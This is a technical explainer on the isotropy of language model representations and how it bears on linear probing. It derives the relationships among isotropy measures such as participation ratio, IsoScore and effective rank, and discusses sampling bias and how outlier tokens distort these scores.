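# Isotropy of language model representations and its effect on linear probing

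## Hidden states, covariance and linear probes

A set of vectors is isotropic when its variance is the same in every direction. Language models turn text into vectors that are usually far from isotropic, with a few directions accounting for much of the variance. Since about 2017, researchers have worried that this unevenness leaves much of the space underused and makes the vectors harder to use, including for linear probing. In linear probing, a researcher fits a simple classifier or regression to the vectors to test whether they encode a property, such as a word's part of speech or the truth of a statement. Whether isotropy matters for probing depends on some linear algebra and on what a successful probe shows.

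### From texts to a matrix

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector for each one in a table called the embedding matrix. A series of layers then updates these vectors, mixing in information from other tokens. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state, or representation, at that layer. It is a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is 4,096 in Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. The hidden state of "bank" differs between a sentence about rivers and one about loans, even though the word has the same starting vector in both.

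Many studies need one vector per text. *Structured but Silent* (2026), which probes hidden states for the capabilities that a query requires, uses the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model generates anything. In a left-to-right model, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so only the last hidden state can depend on the whole query. With $N$ queries and $L$ layers, this gives an array of size $N \times L \times d$. The hidden states from one layer form a matrix $X$ with $N$ rows, one per text, and $d$ columns.

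Averaging over tokens is another common choice. Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, write engineering sketches as text and average the hidden states over the tokens that describe each geometric element. Changing this rule, the layer or the collection of texts changes $X$, so means, variances and isotropy are properties of a particular $X$, not of the model as a whole. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the claim that a model represents something linearly is well defined only relative to a model, a location in it, a definition of the feature and a dataset.

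### Mean, covariance and principal directions

The mean vector $\bar{x}$ is the average of the $N$ rows of $X$. Centring subtracts it from every row, which moves the cloud of points to the origin and leaves its shape alone. With $X_c$ for the centred matrix, the covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N} X_c^\top X_c ,$$

a table of $d$ rows and $d$ columns. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries record how pairs of coordinates vary together. The variance along any direction, written as a unit vector $u$, is $u^\top \Sigma u$.

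$\Sigma$ has $d$ perpendicular eigenvectors, called the principal directions. Multiplying one of them by $\Sigma$ only scales it, by a factor called its eigenvalue, which equals the variance along that direction. The largest eigenvalue $\mu_1$ is the greatest variance in any direction, $\mu_2$ is the greatest among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on down to $\mu_d$. These eigenvalues form the covariance spectrum.

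Take four points in the plane: (13, 7), (7, 1), (11, 3) and (9, 5). Their mean is (10, 4), and centring turns them into (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each coordinate has variance (9 + 9 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5, and the average product of the two coordinates is (9 + 9 − 1 − 1)/4 = 4, so

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The principal directions are the two diagonals. The variance is 9 along $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and 1 along $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, so the first direction accounts for 90% of the total. Inspecting the coordinates one at a time would not reveal this imbalance, because their variances are equal.

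*IsoScore* (Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, 2021) defines a distribution as isotropic when its covariance matrix is proportional to the identity, $\Sigma = cI$. All the eigenvalues then equal $c$, and anisotropy is any departure from that. The four points have eigenvalues of 9 and 1, so they are anisotropic; eigenvalues of 5 and 5 would make them isotropic. Rotating the cloud or scaling it uniformly doesn't change whether it is isotropic. Neither does shifting its mean, so a perfectly isotropic cloud can be far from the origin.

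### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the name "probe" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, where they studied image classifiers and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. The model's weights stay frozen while the probe is trained. A researcher collects $X$, labels each row, fits the probe on some of the rows and scores it on the rest.

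For a yes-or-no property the usual probe is logistic regression:

$$P(y = 1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top x + b)}} .$$

Here $w$ is a vector of $d$ weights and $b$ is an offset. The weights pick out one direction in the space, and the prediction depends only on how far $x$ lies along it. Fitting means choosing the $w$ and $b$ that give the training labels the highest probability, usually with a penalty on $\|w\|^2$ that keeps the weights small. For a numerical property the counterpart is ridge regression, which minimises

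$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (y_i - w^\top x_i - b)^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2 ,$$

where $\lambda$ is the ridge penalty. With $y_c$ for the centred labels, the best weights are

$$w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\, \tfrac{1}{N} X_c^\top y_c .$$

The covariance matrix sits inside this formula, which is a good reason to suspect some link between isotropy and probing.

Recent papers use fairly similar probe settings. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) fits one penalised logistic regression per layer on 80% of the rows and tests it on the other 20%, with the inverse penalty strength $C$ set to 1.0. *Structured but Silent* also uses $C = 1.0$ for every layer. However, the same $C$ can constrain probes on some layers more than others. If one layer's vectors are ten times as long as another's, a probe on that layer can produce the same outputs with weights a tenth as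 large, so the penalty has much less effect. The way the data are split also matters. Liang and colleagues put all pairs of elements from a given sketch in either the training set or the test set, so that the test measures whether the probe generalises to new sketches.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports a typical success, a classifier that distinguishes true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, using activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B after some preprocessing and projection. Such a score on held-out data shows that a linear rule can recover the property from the vectors, but not whether the model uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this gap to the fact that researchers train the model and the probe in separate steps, without considering the model's own task when they train the probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points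 out that a hidden state can hold leftovers of earlier processing that no later layer uses.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether Google's language model BERT uses the properties that linear probes can read from its hidden states. They repeatedly fitted a linear probe for a property and projected away what the probe had used, then measured how much BERT's word predictions worsened. The damage did not correlate with how well a probe had read the property beforehand. Belinkov contrasts this with an earlier experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues, who adjusted hidden states along the gradients of a probe for subject-verb agreement and improved the model's performance on sentences designed to test agreement. Probes therefore sometimes find information the model uses, but their accuracy does not show when they have done so.

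The gap also appears in recent models. Liang and colleagues tested whether eight language models could identify which of eight relations, such as parallel or tangent, held between two elements of a sketch. Linear probes on the hidden states had macro-F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall, averaged over the classes) between 0.683 and 0.725. The models' own answers to the same items scored between 0.028 and 0.344, and uniform guessing gives about 0.125. Some of the gap may come from the answer format, since the models had to choose a label by its first token, with no examples. Fine-tuning three of the models on 400 labelled pairs improved their answers substantially.

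A probe can also do well by learning the task itself. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can learn these control tasks only by memorising. Selectivity, which is real accuracy minus control accuracy, was 26.0 points for a linear part-of-speech probe (97.2% against 71.2%) and 4.5 points for a probe with a hidden layer (97.3% against 92.8%). *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such tasks hardly resemble language, because they would make "love" always a noun or always a verb.

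### How the concern arose

Concern about isotropy began with static word vectors, which give each word a single vector regardless of context. Arora and colleagues had proposed a theory of why such vectors work, which assumed that they point evenly in all directions. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) found that this assumption failed for every set of vectors they tested. In GloVe, a widely used set, the vectors have an average length of 8.30 and their mean vector has a length of 3.15. If their directions were evenly spread, the mean would be near zero. After centring, roughly 10 of 300 directions dominated the variance, and the top two correlated with word frequency. Removing the mean and the top few directions improved most scores on tests of word meaning, which made the unevenness look like a defect.

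Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, trained a Transformer to translate English into German and found that its word vectors lay in a narrow cone. Almost every pair had a positive cosine similarity, meaning that the angle between them was less than 90 degrees. On their account, each training step pulls the vector of the correct next word towards the current hidden state and pushes every other word's vector away from it. Rare words are seldom the correct next word, so nearly every step pushes their vectors away, and they drift together, away from most hidden states. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) calls this explanation incomplete. The push on a wrong word is proportional to the probability that the model assigns to it, and the pull and the pushes sum to zero, so plain gradient descent would leave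 the average word vector unchanged.

That argument concerns the embedding matrix. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) extended the concern to hidden states in BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. Randomly chosen words in GPT-2 had an average cosine similarity of roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. However, Ethayarajh defined isotropy as uniformity of direction, which is different from equal variance. The four points above have an average cosine similarity of 0.97 because their mean lies far from the origin. Centring them lowers it to −0.33 and leaves $\Sigma$ unchanged. Rudman and colleagues found that GPT-2's mean vector is also large, with entries from −32.36 to 198.19 on a sample of Wikipedia text. A cosine similarity near 1 is therefore weak evidence about the spectrum. Some current work distinguishes the two phenomena. *The Geometry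 of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) uses "degeneration" for high cosine similarity and "anisotropy" for variance dominated by a few axes.

In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) recount that researchers at first treated anisotropy as a pathology, partly because it supposedly complicates probing and linear separation. They also cite later findings that some of the evidence relied on brittle measures, and that full isotropy is not always compatible with the clusters that a linear classifier needs.

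### Unevenness, presence and ease

The claim that anisotropy harms probing conflates three questions. The first is how uneven the spectrum is, which depends only on $\Sigma$, not on the labels. The second is whether any decoding method could recover information about a property from the vectors, which depends on the vectors and labels together. The third is how easily a particular probe can find that information, which also depends on the probe's form, its penalty and the number of labelled examples.

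A layer computes its output from the previous layer's output, so it cannot add information about the input, but it can make that information easier for a linear probe to use. When Alain and Bengio placed probes along ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 after the last block. Results on Liang and colleagues' sketches show the same effect in language models. A linear classifier scored only 0.372 on the raw numbers of a sketch, while gradient-boosted trees, a nonlinear method, reached about 0.70, close to the linear probes on hidden states. The input therefore already contained the relations, and the pretrained models had put them into a form that a linear classifier can use.

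How a property is defined can affect a probe's score as much as the vectors do. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on the board game Othello, where linear probes for black against white stones reached 62–75% and probes for "mine" against "yours" reached 99%. A stone's colour follows from whose stone it is and whose turn it is, so the lower score did not mean that the colour information was missing. Voita and Titov tried to measure how easily a probe can extract a property. As Belinkov describes it, their measure is the length of the shortest code that transmits the labels to someone who already has the representations, and it increases with the probe's complexity as well as its errors.

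A property can be fully present in the data even if it lies along a direction with little variance. In the four points, the (1, −1) diagonal carries a tenth of the variance, yet a linear regression without a penalty exactly recovers a property that depends on position along it. But the probe needs weights three times as large to produce outputs with the same spread as the long diagonal gives, which makes the ridge penalty nine times as large.

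## How isotropy and conditioning are measured

Isotropy measures can give very different results for the same vectors. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, examine a small language model's unembedding matrix, which turns the last hidden state into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The matrix has an effective rank of 74% of the maximum, an average cosine similarity of 0.79, a partition-function ratio of 0.44 and an IsoScore of 0.08. It looks fairly isotropic by effective rank but anisotropic by IsoScore.

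Much of this disagreement arises because the formulas depend on different properties of the representations. Some depend heavily on the mean vector, which is irrelevant to isotropy in the sense of equal variance in every direction. Others depend only on the covariance spectrum, but on different parts of it.

### Average cosine similarity and the partition function

The most common score is the average cosine similarity between random pairs of vectors. Let $\hat{x}_i = x_i/\|x_i\|$ be each vector rescaled to length 1, and let $m$ be the mean of these unit vectors. Then $\|m\|^2$ is the average of $\hat{x}_i^\top \hat{x}_j$ over all $N^2$ ordered pairs. $N$ of those pairs match a vector with itself and contribute exactly 1, so the average over distinct pairs is

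$$\bar{c} = \frac{N\|m\|^2 - 1}{N - 1} \approx \|m\|^2 .$$

Average cosine similarity is therefore close to the squared length of the mean unit vector. The value for the four example points is negative after centring because their unit vectors cancel, so $m = 0$ regardless of the variances along the two diagonals.

Rudman and colleagues tested average cosine similarity on ten-dimensional Gaussian clouds with identity covariance, which are isotropic. As they raised every entry of the mean from 0 to 20, the average cosine rose towards 1, wrongly indicating anisotropy. The opposite error can occur with centred data. A centred cloud with variances of 75 and 1 is almost a line, but its average cosine is near 0, which is supposed to indicate isotropy.

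Mistaking low average cosine similarity for isotropy can also affect training. In *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, Rudman and Eickhoff (2023) fine-tuned BERT and two related models with a penalty on average cosine similarity. The penalty shifted the mean activations, mostly in one coordinate. The last layers remained extremely anisotropic, scoring between 0.004 and 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is isotropic and the score depends only on the covariance.

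Mu and Viswanath used a ratio that depends on both the mean and the spectrum:

$$I = \frac{\min_{\|c\|=1} Z(c)}{\max_{\|c\|=1} Z(c)}, \qquad Z(c) = \sum_i e^{c^\top x_i} .$$

$Z$ is the partition function, and a ratio of 1 means that it has the same value in every direction $c$. There is no closed formula for the minimum and maximum, so researchers usually evaluate $Z$ only along the eigenvectors of $X^\top X$. Expanding the exponential to second order shows what goes into the ratio:

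$$I \approx \frac{1 - \|\bar{x}\| + \tfrac{1}{2}s_{\min}}{1 + \|\bar{x}\| + \tfrac{1}{2}s_{\max}} .$$

Here $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of $X^\top X/N$, which is $\Sigma$ computed without subtracting the mean. The approximation equals 1 only if the mean is zero and these eigenvalues are equal. It is too coarse for computing actual values. GloVe's mean vector has a length of 3.15, so the first-order terms alone give (1 − 3.15)/(1 + 3.15) = −0.52, but a ratio of two positive sums can't be negative.

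Mu and Viswanath removed the mean and the top two directions from GloVe, which raised the ratio from 0.065 to 0.6. They removed the mean and three directions from word2vec, another set of static word vectors, which raised it from 0.7 to 0.95. Because they removed the mean and the directions together, these figures don't show how much of the gain came from a flatter spectrum.

The ratio also depends on the scale of the vectors. For a centred Gaussian cloud, $Z(c)/N$ approaches $e^{c^\top \Sigma c/2}$ as the number of vectors $N$ grows, so the ratio approaches $e^{-(\mu_1 - \mu_d)/2}$. If the largest and smallest eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2, the ratio is 0.45. Doubling every vector quadruples the eigenvalues and lowers the ratio to 0.04, although the cloud has the same shape.

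Rudman and colleagues also report that the eigenvector version of the ratio changes when the cloud rotates. For a cloud with eigenvalues of 1.8 and 0.2, they found a ratio of 0.445 before rotation and about 0.67 after it. This is unexpected, because the eigenvectors rotate with the data. Reading the eigenvector matrix by rows instead of columns gives $e^{-0.4}$, or about 0.67, so the defect may be in their code rather than in the measure.

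### Participation ratio, IsoScore and the Batra score

The participation ratio depends only on the covariance spectrum:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{(\sum_i \mu_i)^2}{\sum_i \mu_i^2} .$$

If $k$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, PR equals $k$. In general, it is a count of directions that gives little weight to those with small eigenvalues. Computing PR doesn't require finding the eigenvalues, because $\sum\mu_i$ is the sum of the diagonal of $\Sigma$ and $\sum\mu_i^2$ is the sum of the squares of all its entries. The four example points have eigenvalues of 9 and 1, so their PR is 100/82, or about 1.22.

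Rudman and colleagues reached IsoScore by a longer route. They normalise the spectrum to $\hat{\mu} = \sqrt{d}\,\mu/\|\mu\|$, which gives it the same length as the vector of ones, $\mathbf{1}$. The distance between these two vectors, divided by its largest possible value, is the isotropy defect:

$$\delta = \frac{\|\hat{\mu} - \mathbf{1}\|}{\sqrt{2(d - \sqrt{d})}} .$$

They then convert the defect into a number of dimensions $k$ and rescale $k$ to run from 0 to 1:

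$$k = \frac{\left(d - \delta^2 (d - \sqrt{d})\right)^2}{d}, \qquad \mathrm{IsoScore} = \frac{k - 1}{d - 1} .$$

Most of this cancels. Both vectors have squared length $d$, so $\|\hat{\mu} - \mathbf{1}\|^2 = 2d - 2\sum\hat{\mu}_i$. The normalisation gives $\sum\hat{\mu}_i = \sqrt{d}\sum\mu_i/\|\mu\| = \sqrt{d\,\mathrm{PR}}$. Substituting both into the defect gives

$$\delta^2(d - \sqrt{d}) = d - \sqrt{d\,\mathrm{PR}} .$$

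The large bracket in the formula for $k$ is then $\sqrt{d\,\mathrm{PR}}$, so $k = \mathrm{PR}$ and

$$\mathrm{IsoScore} = \frac{\mathrm{PR} - 1}{d - 1} .$$

Bernas and colleagues derive the same closed form for IsoScore*, Rudman and Eickhoff's later variant. The identity also matches published numbers. Rudman and colleagues report that sampled points with variances of 3 and 1 use 1.61 dimensions, and that points with variances of 75 and 1 use 1.03. The exact participation ratios are 1.60 and 1.03.

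Converting a score back to PR makes it easier to interpret, because a low score can still correspond to a PR far above the minimum of 1. Rudman and colleagues found IsoScores below 0.18 for every language model they tested. With $d = 768$, a score of 0.18 corresponds to a PR of 139.

Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, use a formula that looks unrelated. Their method chooses which layers of a pretrained model to give to a classifier, partly by their isotropy, which they define as the mean eigenvalue over the standard deviation of the eigenvalues:

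$$\mathrm{Iso} = \frac{\bar{\mu}}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\mu) + \epsilon}} ,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Since $\mathrm{Var}(\mu) = \frac{1}{d}\sum\mu_i^2 - \bar{\mu}^2$, dividing by $\bar{\mu}^2$ gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{\bar{\mu}^2} = \frac{d\sum\mu_i^2}{(\sum\mu_i)^2} - 1 = \frac{d}{\mathrm{PR}} - 1 .$$

With $\epsilon = 0$, the Batra score is therefore $1/\sqrt{d/\mathrm{PR} - 1}$.

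PR, IsoScore and the Batra score are thus one measure on different scales. For a fixed $d$, they rank any set of layers in the same order, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The choice of scale can still matter when a score is used in a loss. IsoScore is at most 1, whereas the Batra score passes 1 at PR = $d/2$ and grows without limit as the spectrum flattens. Batra and colleagues add a multiple of $1 - \mathrm{Iso}$ to the loss, so a nearly isotropic layer can lower the loss by a very large amount, limited only by $\epsilon$.

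A PR also hides in a clustering score from Tsitsulin, Munkhoeva and Perozzi (2023), which they build from the dot products between all pairs of unit vectors. The average squared cosine, with self-pairs included, is exactly 1/PR for the uncentred covariance of the unit vectors. Squaring the cosines therefore turns a measure of the mean into a measure of spread, although the mean still affects it. (Their printed formula seems to lack a square that its normalising terms require.)

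Superficially similar formulas can behave quite differently:

- **Variance of the eigenvalues.** During fine-tuning, Batra and colleagues penalise $\mathrm{Var}(\mu)$ without dividing by the mean. Halving every vector cuts this penalty sixteenfold and leaves isotropy unchanged.
- **Variance of the coordinates' variances.** *MIC* (2026) penalises the standard deviation of the coordinates' variances over their mean. Both coordinates of the four example points have variance 5, so this penalty is zero. The same ratio computed from the eigenvalues is 0.8.
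- **The largest eigenvalue alone.** *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026), which concerns a training method, lists smaller values of $\mu_1$ as more isotropic. In one layer of its test model, a cap lowered $\mu_1$ from 453 to 121 but raised its share of the total variance from 36% to 42%. The paper also reports PR, which does not have this problem.

PR and related measures do not depend on the eigenvectors. Bernas and colleagues point out that two covariance matrices with the same eigenvalues have the same IsoScore*, even if the variance lies in different directions. Likewise, the four example points have an IsoScore of 0.22 whether a probe's target varies along the long diagonal or the short one.

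### Effective rank, decay exponent and condition number

Effective rank replaces the squares in PR with an entropy. Let $p_i = \mu_i/\sum_j \mu_j$ be each direction's share of the variance. Then

$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right) .$$

Like PR, it equals $k$ for $k$ equal eigenvalues. Many authors instead compute the shares from the singular values of the data matrix. For centred data these are $\sigma_i = \sqrt{N\mu_i}$, and taking square roots narrows the gap between strong and weak directions, so this version is never smaller than the eigenvalue version. Kulkarni and colleagues use singular values and divide the result by its maximum. Tsitsulin and colleagues also use them, for a score called RankMe, but their printed formula omits the exponential. Neither definition includes centring, so a large mean vector can add a large singular value.

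Tsitsulin and colleagues also describe NESum, the total variance divided by $\mu_1$. On centred data it equals the stable rank, a standard quantity in numerical linear algebra. These counts of directions always fall in the same order:

$$\mathrm{NESum} \le \mathrm{PR} \le \mathrm{erank}(\mu) \le \mathrm{erank}(\sigma) \le d .$$

Each count in this chain gives weak directions more weight than the previous count does, so a single large eigenvalue affects NESum the most and the singular-value version of effective rank the least.

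The decay exponent $\alpha$ describes the shape of the spectrum. Researchers estimate it by fitting $\mu_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$, usually with a straight line through a plot of $\log\mu_i$ against $\log i$. An isotropic spectrum has $\alpha = 0$, and larger values mean faster decay. An exact power law with $\alpha = 1$ and $d = 768$ has a PR of about 32 and an IsoScore of 0.04. Papers also differ in whether they fit eigenvalues or singular values, and fitting singular values gives half the exponent. Tsitsulin and colleagues note that statisticians consider the straight-line fit inaccurate. The fit also returns an exponent even when the spectrum is nothing like a power law.

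Domenichelli (2025), in *Shaping Representation Space*, instead counts the principal directions needed to account for 99% of the variance. This count is easy to explain but can depend heavily on the threshold.

Conditioning is distinct from isotropy. The condition number $\kappa = \mu_1/\mu_d$ depends only on the largest and smallest eigenvalues. It bounds how much small errors in the data can change the solution of a linear system, so it is relevant to a probe whose weights involve the inverse of $\Sigma$. Tsitsulin and colleagues compute the condition number of the data matrix, $\sigma_1/\sigma_d$, which for centred data is the square root of $\kappa$.

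Two hypothetical spectra with $d = 768$ show how far these measures can diverge. In spectrum A, one eigenvalue is 1000 and the other 767 are 1. In spectrum B, 767 eigenvalues are 1 and the other is 0.001. Every value in the table comes from applying the formulas above, not from a publication.

| Measure | What it mainly depends on | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition number κ | Largest and smallest eigenvalues | 1000 | 1000 |
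| NESum | Largest eigenvalue's share | 1.8 | 767 |
| Participation ratio | Squared shares | 3.1 | 767 |
| IsoScore | Squared shares | 0.003 | 0.999 |
| Batra score | Squared shares | 0.064 | 27.7 |
| Effective rank, eigenvalues | Entropy of the shares | 35 | 767 |
| Effective rank, singular values | Entropy after square roots | 697 | 767 |
| Directions for 99% of variance | Threshold and tail | 751 | 760 |
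| Fitted decay exponent α | Slope on logarithmic axes | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The two spectra have the same condition number, but their IsoScores are at opposite ends of the range. The measures disagree almost as much on spectrum A alone. Its dominant direction accounts for 57% of the variance, so NESum and PR are small. The remaining 43% is spread equally over 767 weak directions, so the singular-value effective rank is 91% of the maximum and the fitted exponent is nearly zero. Effective rank also indicates more isotropy than IsoScore does for Kulkarni and colleagues' unembedding matrix.

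Batra and colleagues write that high isotropy indicates a well-conditioned embedding. Spectrum B is a counterexample, and a more extreme one is easy to make. Lowering its smallest eigenvalue to zero makes $\kappa$ infinite and leaves IsoScore at 0.9987. The implication does hold in the other direction, because a small $\kappa$ forces a high PR. Kantorovich's inequality gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{PR}}{d} \ge \frac{4\kappa}{(1 + \kappa)^2} .$$

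When the condition number $\kappa$ is 2, the participation ratio (PR) must be at least 89% of the dimension $d$. When $\kappa = 1000$, the minimum falls to 0.4% of $d$, or 3.07 for $d = 768$. Spectrum A has a PR of 3.12, so it is nearly as anisotropic as a spectrum with $\kappa = 1000$ can be.

### Different formulas under the name IsoScore

A paper that reports an IsoScore may not have used the formula of Rudman and colleagues. Domenichelli defines IsoScore as $1 - \delta$, which stops at the defect and omits the conversion to a number of dimensions. *Isotropy Cliffs* (2026) describes its IsoScore as a linear transformation of the defect, with 1 for perfect uniformity and 0 for collapse. That description also amounts to $1 - \delta$, although it may be a loose account of the original procedure. Since

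$$\delta^2 = \frac{\sqrt{d} - \sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}}{\sqrt{d} - 1} ,$$

this version still puts spectra of the same dimension in the same order as the original. Only the numbers change. Spectrum A gets 0.014 instead of 0.003.

Kulkarni and colleagues attribute a third formula to Rudman and colleagues. They measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, from the shares $p_i$ to a uniform distribution. They divide it by its maximum, $\ln d$, and subtract the result from 1. The divergence equals $\ln d$ minus the entropy of the shares, so this score simplifies to

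$$\frac{\ln \mathrm{erank}(\mu)}{\ln d} .$$

It is an effective rank on a logarithmic scale, and for spectrum A it equals 0.54.

The entropy formula can even reverse a comparison. A spectrum with ten equal eigenvalues and 758 zeros has an original IsoScore of 0.012, above spectrum A's 0.003, but an entropy score of 0.35, below spectrum A's 0.54. Anyone who compares IsoScores between papers therefore needs to check which formula each paper used, and ideally its code.

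### How many vectors the scores need

All these scores use a covariance matrix estimated from $N$ vectors, and sampling noise makes that matrix look less isotropic than the true one. By chance, the sample varies too much in some directions and too little in others, so even a perfectly flat spectrum produces unequal eigenvalues. For Gaussian data, noise adds about $(\sum\mu_i)^2/N$ to the expected sum of squared eigenvalues, which gives

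$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{sample}}} \approx \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}} + \frac{1}{N} .$$

Rudman and Eickhoff showed the effect with a 768-dimensional Gaussian distribution with variances of 10, 6, 4 and 4 in four directions and 1 in the rest. Its true IsoScore is about 0.86, but small samples gave much lower values. The approximation above predicts 0.44 for 700 vectors. Rudman and Eickhoff recommend samples much larger than $d$ and warn that the problem affects most earlier measurements of isotropy.

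Under this formula, the size of the bias depends on $N$ relative to PR, so it is severe for flat spectra and slight for very uneven ones. With 768 vectors, spectrum A's estimated PR would fall only from 3.12 to about 3.11, while a perfectly isotropic spectrum's would fall from 768 to about 384. Small samples therefore make layers look more alike than they are. This calculation assumes independent draws, but tokens from the same text are not independent, so the number of tokens can overstate the effective sample size.

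The condition number is more fragile because it depends on the smallest eigenvalue, $\mu_d$. If $N \le d$, the centred data cannot vary in every direction, so $\mu_d$ is zero and $\kappa$ is infinite. As $N$ grows beyond $d$, the sample $\kappa$ approaches its true value slowly. For isotropic data, whose true $\kappa$ is 1, the Marchenko–Pastur law of random matrix theory predicts a sample $\kappa$ of about 34 when $N = 2d$ and 3.7 when $N = 10d$.

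Experiments on real representations also show that these scores need many vectors to be accurate. Tsitsulin and colleagues computed several scores on subsets of vectors from ImageNet image classifiers and compared them with the values for the full training set. RankMe and stable rank needed 16,384 vectors to come within 5% of the full value, NESum needed 32,768 and the condition number needed 65,536. The decay exponent did not come within 5% at any size they tried, up to 65,536.

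Average cosine similarity is much less sensitive to sample size. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so the standard error of an average over 1,000 independent pairs is at most about 0.03. Rudman and colleagues sampled 250,000 pairs and found language models far more isotropic by this measure than earlier studies had, some of which used only 1,000 pairs. They suggest sampling noise as the likely reason, but a difference that large probably has another cause, such as a different choice of tokens or layers.

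To make IsoScore usable on the small batches that training requires, Rudman and Eickhoff introduced IsoScore*. It applies the IsoScore formula to the eigenvalues of a blended covariance matrix:

$$\Sigma_\zeta = (1 - \zeta)\,\Sigma_{\text{batch}} + \zeta\,\Sigma_{\text{ref}} ,$$

where $\Sigma_{\text{ref}}$ comes from a much larger sample of the same distribution. (Their text swaps the two weights, but their algorithm has this form, and only this form reduces to the ordinary IsoScore at $\zeta = 0$, as they say it should.) Statisticians call such blending shrinkage. A simpler form of it adds a multiple of the identity to the sample covariance, which makes the matrix invertible but also pushes the score towards isotropy. Blending with a good estimate of the true covariance avoids that bias.

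How well shrinkage works depends on $\zeta$. It replaces the error term $1/N$ with roughly $(1 - \zeta)^2/N$, plus a small contribution from the reference sample. For Rudman and Eickhoff's test distribution, with a batch of 700 and a reference sample of 75,000, the predicted score rises from 0.44 without shrinkage to 0.54 at $\zeta = 0.2$ and 0.83 at $\zeta = 0.8$. IsoScore* values from small batches are therefore comparable only when the batch size and $\zeta$ are the same.

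## How dominant directions distort the measures

Sampling more vectors reduces noise, but a single direction can still control an isotropy score. Such a direction can come from a mean vector that all tokens share, a coordinate with unusually large variance, or a few tokens with enormous values. Centring removes the shared mean, but it leaves the variance of an outlier coordinate unchanged and barely reduces the effect of a few extreme tokens.

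### The limit that one direction sets

Suppose that a share $s$ of the total variance lies along one direction. The first principal direction has the greatest variance of all, so its share $p_1$ is at least $s$. PR is one over the sum of the squared shares, which gives

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2} \le \frac{1}{p_1^2} \le \frac{1}{s^2} .$$

At $s = 0.9$, PR is at most 1.23. With $d = 768$, that puts IsoScore at no more than 0.0003.

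The other 767 directions then have little effect on PR. It is 1.23 if they share the remaining 10% of the variance equally and 1.22 if one of them has all of it. As with spectrum A, effective rank is higher. With equal sharing, it is 2.7 when computed from eigenvalues and 552 when computed from singular values.

### A shared mean and a few displaced tokens

Suppose a set of 768-dimensional vectors has mean zero and variance 1 in every direction. If every vector moves 100 units along one axis, the average squared value on that axis, without centring, becomes $100^2 + 1 = 10{,}001$. If only 1% of the vectors move, but by 1000 units, the average is the same, $0.01 \times 1000^2 + 1 = 10{,}001$. The eigenvalues of $X^\top X/N$ are therefore identical in both cases, and one axis accounts for 93% of their sum.

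Centring tells the two clouds apart. If a fraction $p$ of the vectors move by $\Delta$, the mean moves by $p\Delta$ and the variance on the axis becomes

$$1 + p(1-p)\Delta^2 .$$

When every vector moves, $p = 1$ and the extra term vanishes, so the centred cloud is isotropic. If only 1% move, the axis has a variance of 9,901 out of a total of 10,668 (93%), giving a PR of 1.16 and an IsoScore of 0.0002. Dropping the displaced 1% restores the original isotropic cloud, though sampling noise in the remaining 99,000 vectors would put the estimated PR at about 762 instead of 768.

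The next table keeps $\Delta$ at 1000 and varies the fraction of displaced tokens. All values are for centred data and come from the formula above.

| Tokens displaced | Share of variance on the axis | PR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13% | 768 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 12% | 69 |
| 1 in 1,024 | 56% | 3.2 |
| 1 in 128 | 91% | 1.21 |
| 1 in 100 | 93% | 1.16 |
| Half | 99.7% | 1.01 |
| All | 0.13% | 768 |

Displacing one token in 10,000 can cut PR from 768 to 69. PR can also depend on the length of the sequences into which the corpus is split. If only the first token of each sequence is displaced, PR is 1.21 for sequences of 128 tokens and 3.2 for sequences of 1,024 tokens, even if the remaining tokens have the same distribution.

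Average cosine similarity does not detect the problem. With 1% of tokens displaced, it is about 0.0001 before centring, because each vector counts equally whatever its length. Centring then moves the other 99% of tokens to −10 on the axis, which gives them a shared direction and raises the average to about 0.11. Centring is supposed to lower this measure, but it can raise it when a few extreme tokens shift the mean away from the rest.

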